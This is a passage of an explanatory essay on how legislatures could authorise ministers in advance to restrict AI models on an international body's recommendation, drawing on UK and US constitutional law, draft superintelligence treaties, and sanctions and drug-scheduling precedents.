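# Authorising governments in advance to act on the recommendations of an international AI body

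## What does it mean to authorise a government in advance?

Advance authorisation means that a legislature passes a law before an event so that the executive (ministers, a president or a regulator) can act when stated conditions hold, without waiting for a new statute. It has precedents in sanctions, drug control, public health and the law on chemical weapons. In these fields, an international body may ask for a measure that only national governments can impose. In artificial intelligence (AI), such a law would let a government restrict a company's model within hours or days of a recommendation from an international AI body.

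No country appears to have combined these elements for AI. Some draft AI treaties provide for fast international decisions, and some national bills contain emergency powers, but no published design seems to combine the two under this name. The legal problem is much older than AI and arises because states can promise one another things that a court will not enforce against a private firm.

### From a recommendation to an order

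Suppose an international AI body concludes that a newly released model can break into computer networks without human help, and asks its member states to suspend public access to the model. The company that runs it does not yet have to do anything.

The chain begins with an international decision, whose force depends on the body's founding treaty. A recommendation formally asks states to take a measure but does not by itself legally bind them. Member states have promised by treaty to carry out a binding decision, so a state that disregards one breaks international law. A legislature can already exercise some control at this stage by restricting how its ministers vote. For example, an Act of 2011 barred British ministers from voting for certain European Union (EU) decisions without approval in both a statute and a referendum. The UK Supreme Court described this rule in *Miller*, its 2017 judgment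 on how the United Kingdom could leave the EU.

Ministers then read the recommendation, take advice and decide whether to follow it. They can also refuse to follow a binding decision, but doing so puts the state in breach of its treaty.

A government that wants to comply needs legal authority, and getting it can take months. Ministers cannot order a company to withdraw a product merely because an international body has asked them to, or because they think it wise. As the Supreme Court put it, "ministers' intentions are not law". They can act the same day if a statute already gives them the power, but otherwise they must ask the legislature for one. Advance authorisation is mainly a way to get this authority before a recommendation arrives.

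Once authorised, the minister makes the order. It will often be delegated legislation, which is a set of rules with the force of law that the executive makes under a power given by statute. Lawyers call the clause that gives the power and states its purpose an enabling power. In the example, the order might cover every company that offers a certain kind of model or name a single firm, and it would set out what the company must stop doing and until when.

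The company then withdraws the model, a regulator checks that it has done so, and a court can punish a refusal if the statute created a penalty. The company can ask a court to review whether the minister stayed within the statutory power, and the legislature can consider whether the order should continue. The Supreme Court noted in *Miller* that regulations which go beyond their enabling statute are invalid even if both Houses of Parliament have approved them. A later vote of approval therefore cannot validate an order that the original statute did not cover, which makes the initial drafting of the statute important.

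*Post Office v Estuary Radio* (1968), a broadcasting case that the court discussed in the same judgment, helps to explain how a law passed years earlier can prohibit something that was lawful yesterday. The Crown had extended the country's territorial waters, and broadcasting from ships in the added area became a crime. The government had changed the facts to which an existing law applied, without making a new law. A recommendation could have the same effect if Parliament had already written the prohibition and made the recommendation a condition for applying it. An important difference is that the British government drew the new boundary itself, whereas a body outside the country would supply the new fact about an AI model.

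### Why a recommendation has no force of its own

British law treats treaties and domestic law as separate, a doctrine called dualism. The government makes treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers that remain with the Crown and that ministers now exercise without needing a vote in Parliament. Because Parliament need not vote, treaties alone cannot change anyone's rights at home. 36 Group (2023), a set of barristers' chambers, cites Lord Oliver's statement in the *Tin Council* case that a treaty forms no part of English law until legislation incorporates it. The principle dates from the *Case of Proclamations* of 1610, in which Sir Edward Coke denied that the King could change the law by proclamation. If ministers could create domestic legal duties by making treaties, they would regain the power that the King lost. Binding decisions and recommendations therefore both need a statute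 to change domestic law.

Other constitutions make treaties part of domestic law directly. Under the Supremacy Clause of the United States Constitution, treaties are part of the "supreme Law of the Land". Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, written for the research service of the US Congress, that the courts have narrowed that phrase by distinguishing between treaty provisions that are self-executing and those that are not. A self-executing provision takes effect as federal law on ratification. A provision that is not self-executing binds the United States towards other countries, but American courts will not generally enforce it until Congress legislates, and any older domestic law on the subject still applies until then.

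Even if an AI treaty were self-executing, the United States would probably still need an enabling statute, at least for orders backed by punishment. Mulligan cites lower courts that have said or suggested that treaty rules penalising individuals need domestic legislation. The US Supreme Court has not addressed the question directly, but many courts and commentators agree that a treaty cannot exercise powers that the Constitution gives to Congress alone. According to Mulligan, non-binding instruments leave existing legal authority unchanged, and a non-binding recommendation from an AI body would presumably do the same. A president who received one would have only the powers Congress had already granted. On the narrow question of ordering a company to stop, the United States and the United Kingdom are closer than their constitutional texts suggest.

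### How long the ordinary routes take

A British government that lacks a suitable power has to introduce a bill, which usually takes between several months and over a year to pass, according to Westminster Brief's *How Parliament makes laws* (2026). The bill to amend the Arbitration Act, for example, took about seven months, from July 2024 to royal assent (the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act) in February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Acts of Parliament currently before Parliament*). The bill for a football regulator took almost nine months (Parallel Parliament, *Government Bills currently before Parliament*). The customary pauses between stages account for part of this time. Those listed in the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* add up to about ten weeks across the two Houses, not counting days of debate. In Canada, the average government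 bill took over 250 calendar days just before the Covid-19 pandemic (Feldman and Brandstater, 2023).

Parliament can go much faster, which is the best argument against advance authorisation. According to the House of Lords Library's *Fast-tracking legislation*, ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020 and it had cleared both Houses by 25 March. The bill that implemented the trade agreement with the EU went through every stage on 30 December 2020. But a one-day bill needs a text already drafted, a government that controls the Commons timetable, and peers willing to suspend a 1715 rule against taking two stages in a day. It also reduces scrutiny. In 2009 the Lords Constitution Committee warned that fast-tracking could lead to knee-jerk reactions and let ministers slip non-urgent matters into urgent bills. The Coronavirus Act also included extensive delegated powers, so if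 Parliament doesn't authorise a government in advance, it may well pass an enabling power in an emergency anyway, with only a week to debate it.

Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister must lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Only days when both Houses sit count, so the period lasts at least four weeks, and longer across a recess. If the Lords object, the minister can proceed after explaining why. If the Commons object, the minister's explanation is followed by another 21 sitting days, in which the Commons can object again. A minister can also skip the procedure in exceptional cases, unless either House has already voted against the treaty. UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* adds that the government does not have to find time for a debate within the period.

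The Act's definition of "treaty" excludes decisions and similar instruments made under a treaty, unless they amend or replace the treaty itself. Parliament would therefore have its 21 days to consider the agreement founding an AI body, but no such period for the body's recommendations. If governments set the body up by a non-binding memorandum, ministers would not even have to tell Parliament. Parliament could address the gap by including an advance authorisation for acting on recommendations in the implementing legislation, which the Foreign Office normally wants in place before it ratifies a treaty.

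In the United States a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. There is no deadline, and the Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act, leaving the treaty to wait from one Congress to the next, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), studied 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed. Presidents took 1.8 years on average to send a treaty to the Senate, and the Senate took another two years to consent. About a quarter never completed the process. A few extreme cases raise those averages, including one treaty that waited 43 years for a president to send it. The Senate can also act quickly when a treaty matters to it. It approved the 2003 protocols admitting new members to NATO about two months after signature.

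Kelley and Pevehouse attribute much of the delay to competition for time on the Senate floor. Presidents with more allies in Congress sent treaties later, apparently because they preferred to use a friendly majority to pass domestic bills. The theory also predicts that treaties that need implementing legislation, which would include an AI treaty with penalties for companies, will move more slowly.

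Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary statute, with majorities in both chambers, and that statute could also grant the enabling power. Treaties are the exception in American practice. At a hearing printed as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The President, Congress, and Shared Authority over International Accords* (2017), a senator said that more than 90 percent of binding agreements over 80 years had taken some other form. An executive agreement, which the president concludes without the two-thirds vote, might bring the United States into an AI body fairly soon, but it would not necessarily give anyone in Washington the power to fine a company.

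### The parts of an advance authorisation, and three designs

A statute of this kind has to settle six matters, and the drafters can be generous on one and strict on another.

- The trigger is the event or finding that the law requires before the executive may use the power. It could be the recommendation alone, or the recommendation together with a minister's own finding that the danger is serious.
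- The measures allowed are the things an order may require, such as suspending access to a model, stopping a training run or handing over test results.
- The persons covered might be the developers of large models only, or also the companies that rent out computing power and the businesses that build on the models.
- Duration has two parts, the life of each order and the life of the power itself. A sunset is a date on which either one ends unless the legislature renews it.
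- Legislative control means the votes and reports through which members can approve, cancel or question an order.
- Judicial review is the court's check that the minister had the power, found the trigger on proper grounds and followed the required procedure.

A minister could not set aside the conditions of an AI statute by claiming an older prerogative power over the same subject. In *De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), a case about the wartime seizure of property, Lord Parmoor explained that once Parliament has regulated a power by statute, the executive must observe the statute's restrictions and can no longer rely on the prerogative.

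Three basic designs put the parts together differently.

A discretionary enabling power allows but does not require ministers to make an order once the trigger has occurred. The recommendation makes the order lawful, and the minister who signs it is accountable for it domestically.

In automatic incorporation, a statute refers to the current version of an international list or standard, so domestic law changes whenever the list or standard does. The largest British example was section 2 of the European Communities Act 1972. Fairclough (2017), in *New Judgment*, summarises it as authorising a "dynamic process" by which EU law became a source of UK law.

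Under a guaranteed quick vote, the legislature still decides, but its members must vote on the measure by a set deadline. If they reject it, domestic law does not change.

Automatic incorporation removes the government's decision from the process, so it is the fastest of the three and the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a recommendation is only a request. The quick vote counts as advance authorisation if members vote on an order that the minister has already drafted under an existing power, but not if they vote on a new bill, because then the law passed in advance has only sped up ordinary legislation.

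### Speed and accountability

The argument for speed is that legislatures, regulators and courts cannot keep up with the rate at which AI systems gain new abilities, as Chesterman and Hall (2026) claim in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. They give no measured rate, so their claim cannot settle whether a government needs to act within days or could take months. The slowness of legislation is easier to document. More than three years passed between the first draft of the EU's AI Act and its signature, according to a commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. The case for advance authorisation, however, depends less on the general pace of progress than on how long after the international body identifies a danger the harm becomes hard to reverse. Harm may become hard to reverse, for instance, once thousands of users have downloaded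 a model that the company can no longer recall. If this takes less than about ten weeks, a bill on the normal timetable will come too late. Chesterman and Hall themselves propose something more modest, an international agency for evidence, testing standards and incident reporting that would not license every model. Their argument therefore supports early warning more directly than emergency orders.

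The objection is that legislators who pass such a law vote on a class of future cases without having seen any of them, and that no electorate chose the people whose finding makes the power available. Parliament already has little control over the international half of the process. In a Lords debate of March 2026, which appears in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, a member of the committee that examines treaties quoted a witness who had called the 21-day procedure "a weak and insufficient mechanism". An opinion article, PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, calls the country an international outlier. An advance authorisation built on that procedure would give domestic force to decisions that Parliament had hardly examined, and automatic incorporation would do so without a minister to hold responsible.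 Supporters can fairly answer that emergency bills also concentrate power in the executive, as the Institute for Government points out, and that a discretionary power at least leaves a named minister to question. But members might not be equipped to question that minister well. Alex Read, an associate of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, wants parliaments to set up specialised AI committees and hire their own technical staff. Without such support, members would have little basis for judging whether the danger behind an order was real. Even a well-staffed committee could not stop the order if it could only write reports.

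## Which international AI body would make the recommendations, and how fast could it decide?

As of December 2026, no government appears to have promised to act when an international body recommends restricting an AI model. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a discussion forum, several countries run institutes that test models, and the United States and China have agreed to talk. Bodies with emergency powers exist only in draft treaties by researchers who want to control or halt the development of the most capable systems. Two of these drafts would let a single official change the rules immediately, but they contain much less detail on how the change would bind a company inside a member state.

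### What exists in December 2026

The UN separates scientific advice from political discussion. In September 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and invited candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In a speech the UN published as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, he described the Panel as 40 experts who would serve as "the world's early warning system and evidence engine". Their assessments inform the Dialogue, where every country has a seat and governments meet industry and civil society to make their rules more compatible. Guterres mentioned no power to ask governments to restrict a particular model. A legislature could still pass a law triggered by a Panel finding, but a government that ignored the finding would break no promise to other states.

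The national testing institutes work much more directly with the models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China has no official one, though researchers have identified five Chinese institutions that together perform similar functions. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Developers often cooperate with the institutes voluntarily, and an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country. In that case, a warning about an American model would come from the American institute, and other governments would have to accept results they could not reproduce. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

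The United States announced in September 2026 that it and China would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Most of the leading developers are in these two countries, so a warning passed between their governments could lead to action sooner than a UN report would. But the dialogue does not include other states, and it is not an independent body that makes findings.

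A drafter choosing a body to name in a statute therefore has poor options. The Panel has worldwide standing but no role in emergencies. The institutes can examine models, but they answer to their own governments.

### The calls of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, initiated by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The first states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), which cites the Canadian prime minister's office. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to accountability throughout the industry, and to sharing information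 and developing early warning systems. They declare in the text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

Developers also promised to disclose known risks and build mechanisms for interrupting their models, but the French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). An interruption mechanism would make an emergency order easier to carry out, but it would not give any government the legal power to issue such an order. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, which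 leaves little room for a shared duty to act on a single body's recommendation.

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres went further and called on states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within the next year, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. But when he presented the summit's collective call the same day, he said only that it asked states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor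 will have to pursue the one-year deadline.

Even if states meet the deadline, they may not create a body that can ask for emergency measures. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the summit aimed at common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, not at a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said there that the framework should help each country build its own means of assessing and managing risk. By his figures, high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, and low-income countries have six. Those teams matter for advance authorisation because a minister who receives a recommendation needs officials who can judge it and enforce any resulting order. A framework like the one Gill described would supply findings and trained staff but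 leave each government free to decide what to do with them.

### Emergency powers in the draft treaties

Researchers have drafted international agreements that go much further. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would cause human extinction if built with anything like current techniques. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a closely related text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation.

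Both texts prohibit any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a computer performs. They require reporting and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The upper limit is slightly below the amount used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. The emergency powers in both texts therefore adjust a prohibition that is already in force. A government that wanted only the power to halt a lightly regulated industry in an emergency could not copy these powers unchanged.

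The treaty published with the book would set up an International Superintelligence Agency under a Director-General. If inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that owners must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days unless an Executive Council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, approves an extension. If the Council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. No state has a veto, and ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough.

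Such a change could put owners in breach of the rules because of chips they already had. Under the book's draft, owners must place any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia's widely used AI chips, in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the Director-General lowered the limit to seven, a university department with a single server containing eight H100s would be in breach the same day. States get 120 days to locate and move their clusters when the treaty enters into force, but the articles provide no grace period for later changes.

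The agency can also order a pause in a training run, or in a whole class of runs, if its monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the agency considers it safe to continue. The article does not specify whether the Director-General or the Council gives the order, and it sets no time limit. The article covers only training, so it does not apply to a model already released to the public, even one that is found to be able to break into computer networks. The Council can impose further restrictions on AI activities, but only after finding that a state violated the treaty.

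Scher and colleagues keep the thirty-day emergency power but change who controls it. Their Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China. An ordinary decision by the Coalition Technical Body stands unless one of them vetoes it, but an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless both approve it. It is unclear from their text whether a veto can end an emergency change sooner, because one clause lets each member veto the technical body's decisions in general and another keeps emergency changes in effect for thirty days.

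Their notes on this article explain that the arrangement lets the technical body decide quickly while centralising as few functions as possible. But the next dangerous model will probably come from an American or Chinese company, and the government with the most to lose commercially could then block the response. They respond that no agreement is viable unless both countries join, and that powerful states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. This is persuasive, because although an agency that could outvote the United States and China would decide quickly, neither country would be likely to join it.

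Other countries would have less say. The two Council members can amend the agreement by consensus, while the remaining parties can only submit suggestions. If Canada passed a law giving effect to the body's decisions, it would tie its domestic law to the choices of two foreign governments. The treaty published with the book protects smaller states more. An amendment recommended by its Council takes effect unless a state rejects it within 90 days, and a single rejection blocks it for everyone. This is a variant of tacit acceptance, in which an amendment binds every party that does not object before a deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a simpler procedure for technical changes than for full amendments.

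None of this would exist for some time even if governments agreed with the plan. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, which they present as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

- The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
- They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports each year and notify each other before major training runs.
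- They lead negotiations on the ban and test methods of verifying it.
- The agreement takes effect, along with the technical body and its emergency powers.
- Governments use the time gained to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
- They put the solutions into practice and allow development to resume safely.

The channel and dialogue announced in September 2026 belong at most to the opening two stages.

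### Drafts without an emergency vote

The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would build on the existing testing institutes. The institutes would set a computing threshold and examine every model above it during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states should ensure that its development was paused. The proposal's summary gives the institutes authority to pause development, but its list of provisions makes states responsible for the pause. This arrangement comes closest to governments carrying out a body's recommendations, and it would be the easiest to start because most of the institutes already exist. However, Scholefield and colleagues give no voting rule, deadline or procedure for disagreements between institutes, so it is unclear how quickly a pause could happen.

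Scholefield and colleagues also review an earlier proposal, the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote in 2023. It would ban systems above a computing cap, initially 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Annual meetings are slow for this purpose, since other researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite think thresholds may need revising every couple of months. The treaty obliges its members to negotiate the creation of an agency but does not create one. For emergencies, each state must prepare and regularly test a plan for halting dangerous development or stopping the spread of a dangerous model, for example by withdrawing customers' online access to it. These plans would cover models already in use, which the pause power in the treaty published with the book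 does not.

Several other proposals would give an international agency a more limited role. Robert Trager and colleagues want an International AI Organisation that certifies countries instead of companies or models. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Macron similarly argued in his message to the Bridgetown summit that accepting the Paris principles should be a condition of access to markets. Such trade pressure could push governments to adopt good laws over several years, but threatening to withdraw a country's certificate would do little about a model that had just been released.

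José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer a framework convention, a broad treaty that leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. States could join without accepting emergency powers and negotiate those separately, but this would require a second round of talks. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick doubt that a new treaty is feasible soon, because states are rivals and ratification is slow. They expect non-binding declarations first, and the events of November 2026 fit their forecast. Modest arrangements can still be expanded later. Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956 and expanded its mandate through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

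### Would a decision within a day be fast enough?

A vote after 24 hours is quick for diplomacy, but a large training run can be quicker. According to Scher and colleagues, 10,000 H100 chips reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 1.2 days, and 100,000 chips in less than three hours. A body that learned of an illegal run as it began would therefore often decide too late.

Both of the superintelligence treaties deal with this by requiring states to report monitored runs before they start. In the book's draft, a run may go ahead if the agency has not replied within thirty days, although the agency can extend its review. In the version by Scher and colleagues, no monitored run may start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing, so a delay holds up the run instead of letting it proceed. When approval is required in advance, the emergency power is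 needed only to tighten the rules if someone discovers that they are too loose.

Gathering evidence may take longer than gathering votes. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model can answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could build a bioweapon with a model's help, which no one could run in a day. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their systems are safe, as regulators do in other dangerous industries. A body could then act quickly, because it would only need to find that this proof was missing. Miotti and Wasil concede that developers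 cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, so a strict version of the rule would stop nearly everything. How fast an international body could decide thus depends heavily on who has to prove what. The conditional treaty is clearer about this than about its timetable, since it requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk.

### What the drafts ask of national law

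The superintelligence treaties rely mainly on binding decisions for their urgent measures. A state that joined would promise not to let any company under its jurisdiction exceed the thresholds, which could change overnight. The Council in the book's draft can also recommend that states take "Protective Actions", which as a last resort include military strikes on AI hardware. A minister who declined to enforce a new threshold might therefore expose the country to such actions.

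The same draft requires each state to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities, and to create or empower an agency that deters restricted research with penalties. States must pass or amend statutes where those penalties need them. The articles on training and chips contain no such explicit duty to legislate, and the treaty does not explain how a threshold changed by the Director-General becomes enforceable against a company the same day. Other provisions would also need legislation, though the draft does not mention it. A state must let international inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, which in a private data centre requires a legal power of entry. It must also make certain confidentiality clauses in employment contracts unenforceable, to protect whistleblowers.

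In their notes on chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take over privately owned chips if it paid compensation, as the Fifth Amendment requires. They also cite two precedents in American law, the 1998 statute that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private industry and the amendment of the Clean Air Act to ban substances that damage the ozone layer. In both cases Congress legislated after the United States had ratified the treaty. That order works for a ban whose terms stay fixed for years, but it is of little use for a threshold that changes at short notice, unless the original statute already allows for the change. Scher and colleagues do not say when, in their six stages, legislatures would pass the necessary laws.

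The conditional treaty makes states responsible for enforcing a pause but does not identify the legal power they would use. Scholefield and colleagues want countries to impose reporting duties on companies that rent out computing power. These duties would help a government find a dangerous training run but would not authorise it to stop one.

Miotti and Wasil's treaty comes nearest to requiring advance authorisation, although it never mentions the idea. Each state is responsible for regulating its own developers and must show in regular tests that it can halt dangerous development quickly. If officials had no power to compel a company to stop, a test would show only whether the company was willing to cooperate. A government that took the duty seriously would therefore need a law granting that power before the test, but the treaty does not specify who may give the order, on what evidence,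 or with what right of appeal.

An emergency change can last only thirty days, and the customary pauses between the stages of a British bill alone take longer than that. The change could therefore take effect and expire before Parliament had finished debating whether ministers should be able to enforce it. The United Kingdom would have been in breach for all thirty days, while the company carried on lawfully.

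## How can a law let ministers carry out an international decision by order?

Parliament could avoid such a breach by giving ministers advance power to enforce the body's decisions. Britain and the United States have had laws of this kind for UN sanctions since the 1940s. Congress later passed one for drugs, and Parliament passed one for infectious disease. Under all of these laws, nobody has to obey an international decision until a domestic official makes an order, but the laws differ in how much that official can decide. Ministers or the president may decline to use their powers under the sanctions and health laws, whereas the drug law requires an official to act and lets them choose only how.

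### Sanctions ordered by the Security Council

UN members agree in Article 25 of the UN Charter to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council" (quoted in International Law Group, *UN security council resolutions (domestic enforcement of)*). Article 41 lets the Council order measures that do not involve armed force, such as trade embargoes.

The British law for carrying out these measures, the *United Nations Act 1946*, has only one working section. If the Council "call upon" the British government to apply measures "to give effect to any decision", the Crown may make "such provision as appears to Him necessary or expedient" by Order in Council. The monarch formally makes the order on the advice of the Privy Council, but in practice ministers decide what it contains. They need only think the provision necessary or expedient for applying the measures, and do not have to find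 that the target of the sanctions did anything wrong. The order can provide for the arrest, trial and punishment of offenders, and the Act sets no maximum sentence. Ministers must lay the order before Parliament immediately after making it, but neither House has to approve it.

The process can be very short. Ministers made *The Terrorism (United Nations Measures) Order 2006* on 10 October 2006, laid it before Parliament the next day and brought it into force the day after that. The resolutions it relied on dated from 2001 and 2002, so the power doesn't lapse if ministers leave it unused for years. (The Supreme Court quashed this order in 2010, in *Ahmed v HM Treasury*.)

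Other Commonwealth countries have very similar laws. Canada's *United Nations Act* (1985) and India's *United Nations (Security Council) Act, 1947* also let the government act when the UN Security Council calls on it to apply a measure. New Zealand's *United Nations Act 1946* adds that a conflict with an Act of Parliament does not invalidate a regulation.

Section 5 of the American UN Participation Act of 1945, which appears in govinfo's *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*, applies when the Security Council calls on the United States to carry out measures it has decided on. The president "may, to the extent necessary to apply such measures", investigate, regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications with a foreign country or its nationals. The president therefore cannot use the section to go further than the Council did.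 Congress also set the maximum penalties for wilfully breaking an order, which are a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. Until 2010 they were $10,000 and ten years.

The Council imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda on 17 May 1994. President Clinton signed an order on 26 May, using the authority Congress had given the president in advance under section 5, and it took effect at 11:59 that night. The order prohibited arms sales even where a seller already had a contract or an export licence. It also authorised the Secretaries of State and Commerce to write the rules for any other arms embargo the Council imposed, so a later embargo would not necessarily need a new presidential order.

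Neither the British Act nor section 5 has an expiry date. American sanctions on Southern Rhodesia began with an order of January 1967 and lasted until President Carter revoked them in December 1979. In 1977 Congress passed a statute requiring certificates of origin for certain imported steel products containing chromium, and in August 1979 it passed another that would end the sanctions on 15 November unless the president reported that ending them would harm the national interest. A legislature can therefore take back part of a power that has no expiry date, but it needs the time and votes to pass a new law.

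According to TURBOFAC's *United Nations Participation Act of 1945 (UNPA), 22 U.S.C. § 287c*, a commercial commentary on sanctions law, presidential orders that carry out UN resolutions usually also rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That Act exempts personal communications, informational materials, donations and travel, but section 5 does not. The difference could matter for AI because a company might argue that a model or its output is informational material.

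In Britain, the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 has largely replaced the 1946 Act for this purpose, although the 1946 Act remains on the statute book. Ministers can act under the 1946 Act only if the Security Council has called on them to do so. The 2018 Act lets them make regulations to comply with UN obligations and also, without a Council decision, to comply with other international obligations or pursue their own aims, such as preventing terrorism or furthering foreign policy.

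The older laws might already apply to AI if the Security Council ordered states to suspend a model, though the United States and China could each veto such an order. The British Act has no limit on subject matter, so ministers could presumably use it against a company in London. Section 5 of the American law mainly concerns dealings with foreign countries and their nationals, so the president could probably stop an American company from serving users abroad, but it is much less clear that he could stop it from serving Americans. A request from a separate AI agency would not trigger either law.

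### Scheduling a drug under a treaty

American law sorts controlled drugs into schedules, each with its own restrictions. Ordinarily, to add a drug, the Attorney General must find that it has a potential for abuse and make the other findings the statute requires for that schedule, according to govinfo's *Authority and criteria for classification of substances* (2018). The health secretary's scientific and medical advice binds the Attorney General, who cannot control a drug if the secretary recommends against it.

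If a treaty requires control of a drug, section 811(d)(1) of title 21 of the US Code provides that the Attorney General "shall issue an order controlling such drug under the schedule he deems ...", as quoted in a federal appeals court judgment published by Justia. He can skip the finding about abuse, the findings for the schedule and the referral to the health secretary, who therefore cannot block control. The court called this a "limited exception" to the normal procedure. In practice, the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issues the order and publishes it in the Federal Register, under a regulation reproduced by FindLaw. The order needs no penalties of its own because the drug laws already punish unauthorised dealing in scheduled substances.

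Officials must still judge whether the treaty requires control and choose the schedule. Their choice of schedule can be fairly wide. A legal analysis reproduced on a campaign website, in *DEA Cannabis Scheduling*, concludes that neither the 1961 drug convention nor American law requires marijuana to be in one of the two strictest schedules. According to that analysis, the DEA can sometimes meet the country's treaty obligations by combining a scheduling decision with other regulations.

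The provision covers only treaties in effect on 1 May 1971. DEA's *International Treaties Compliance* (2023) lists three drug conventions to which the United States now belongs, dating from 1961, 1971 and 1988. The 1988 convention is too recent to be covered, and Congress wrote separate paragraphs for the 1971 convention, on psychotropic substances. Although the cut-off date fixes the treaty, the list of drugs can still grow, because the 1961 convention lets a UN commission add substances on the recommendation of the World Health Organization (WHO). Each addition can create a new obligation. Congress thus accepted future decisions in advance, but from an institution it already knew, acting under a treaty it could read.

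*The Controlled Substances Act An International Private Delegation That Goes Too Far* (2023) argues that the section uniquely violates the principle of non-delegation, which forbids a legislature from handing over its lawmaking power without adequate limits. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for violating that principle since the 1930s, but the article notes that the justices have recently shown interest in reviving it.

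An AI law on this pattern would define several classes of model and attach restrictions to each. Once the international body had decided that a model needed control, an official would have to put it in one of the classes. Companies would know in advance the strictest restrictions an order could impose on them, which they would not know under the 1946 Act. But drafters would have to anticipate which restrictions would be needed. If the strictest class only limited who could use a model, for example, the official could not order a company to stop training the model's successor.

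### Health regulations and the World Health Organization

British public health law comes closest of the three to letting ministers act on a recommendation. Parliament added Part 2A to the *Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984* in 2008. Section 45B, in that Part, lets the Secretary of State, or the Welsh Ministers in Wales, make regulations to give effect to "any international agreement or arrangement relating to the spread of infection or contamination".

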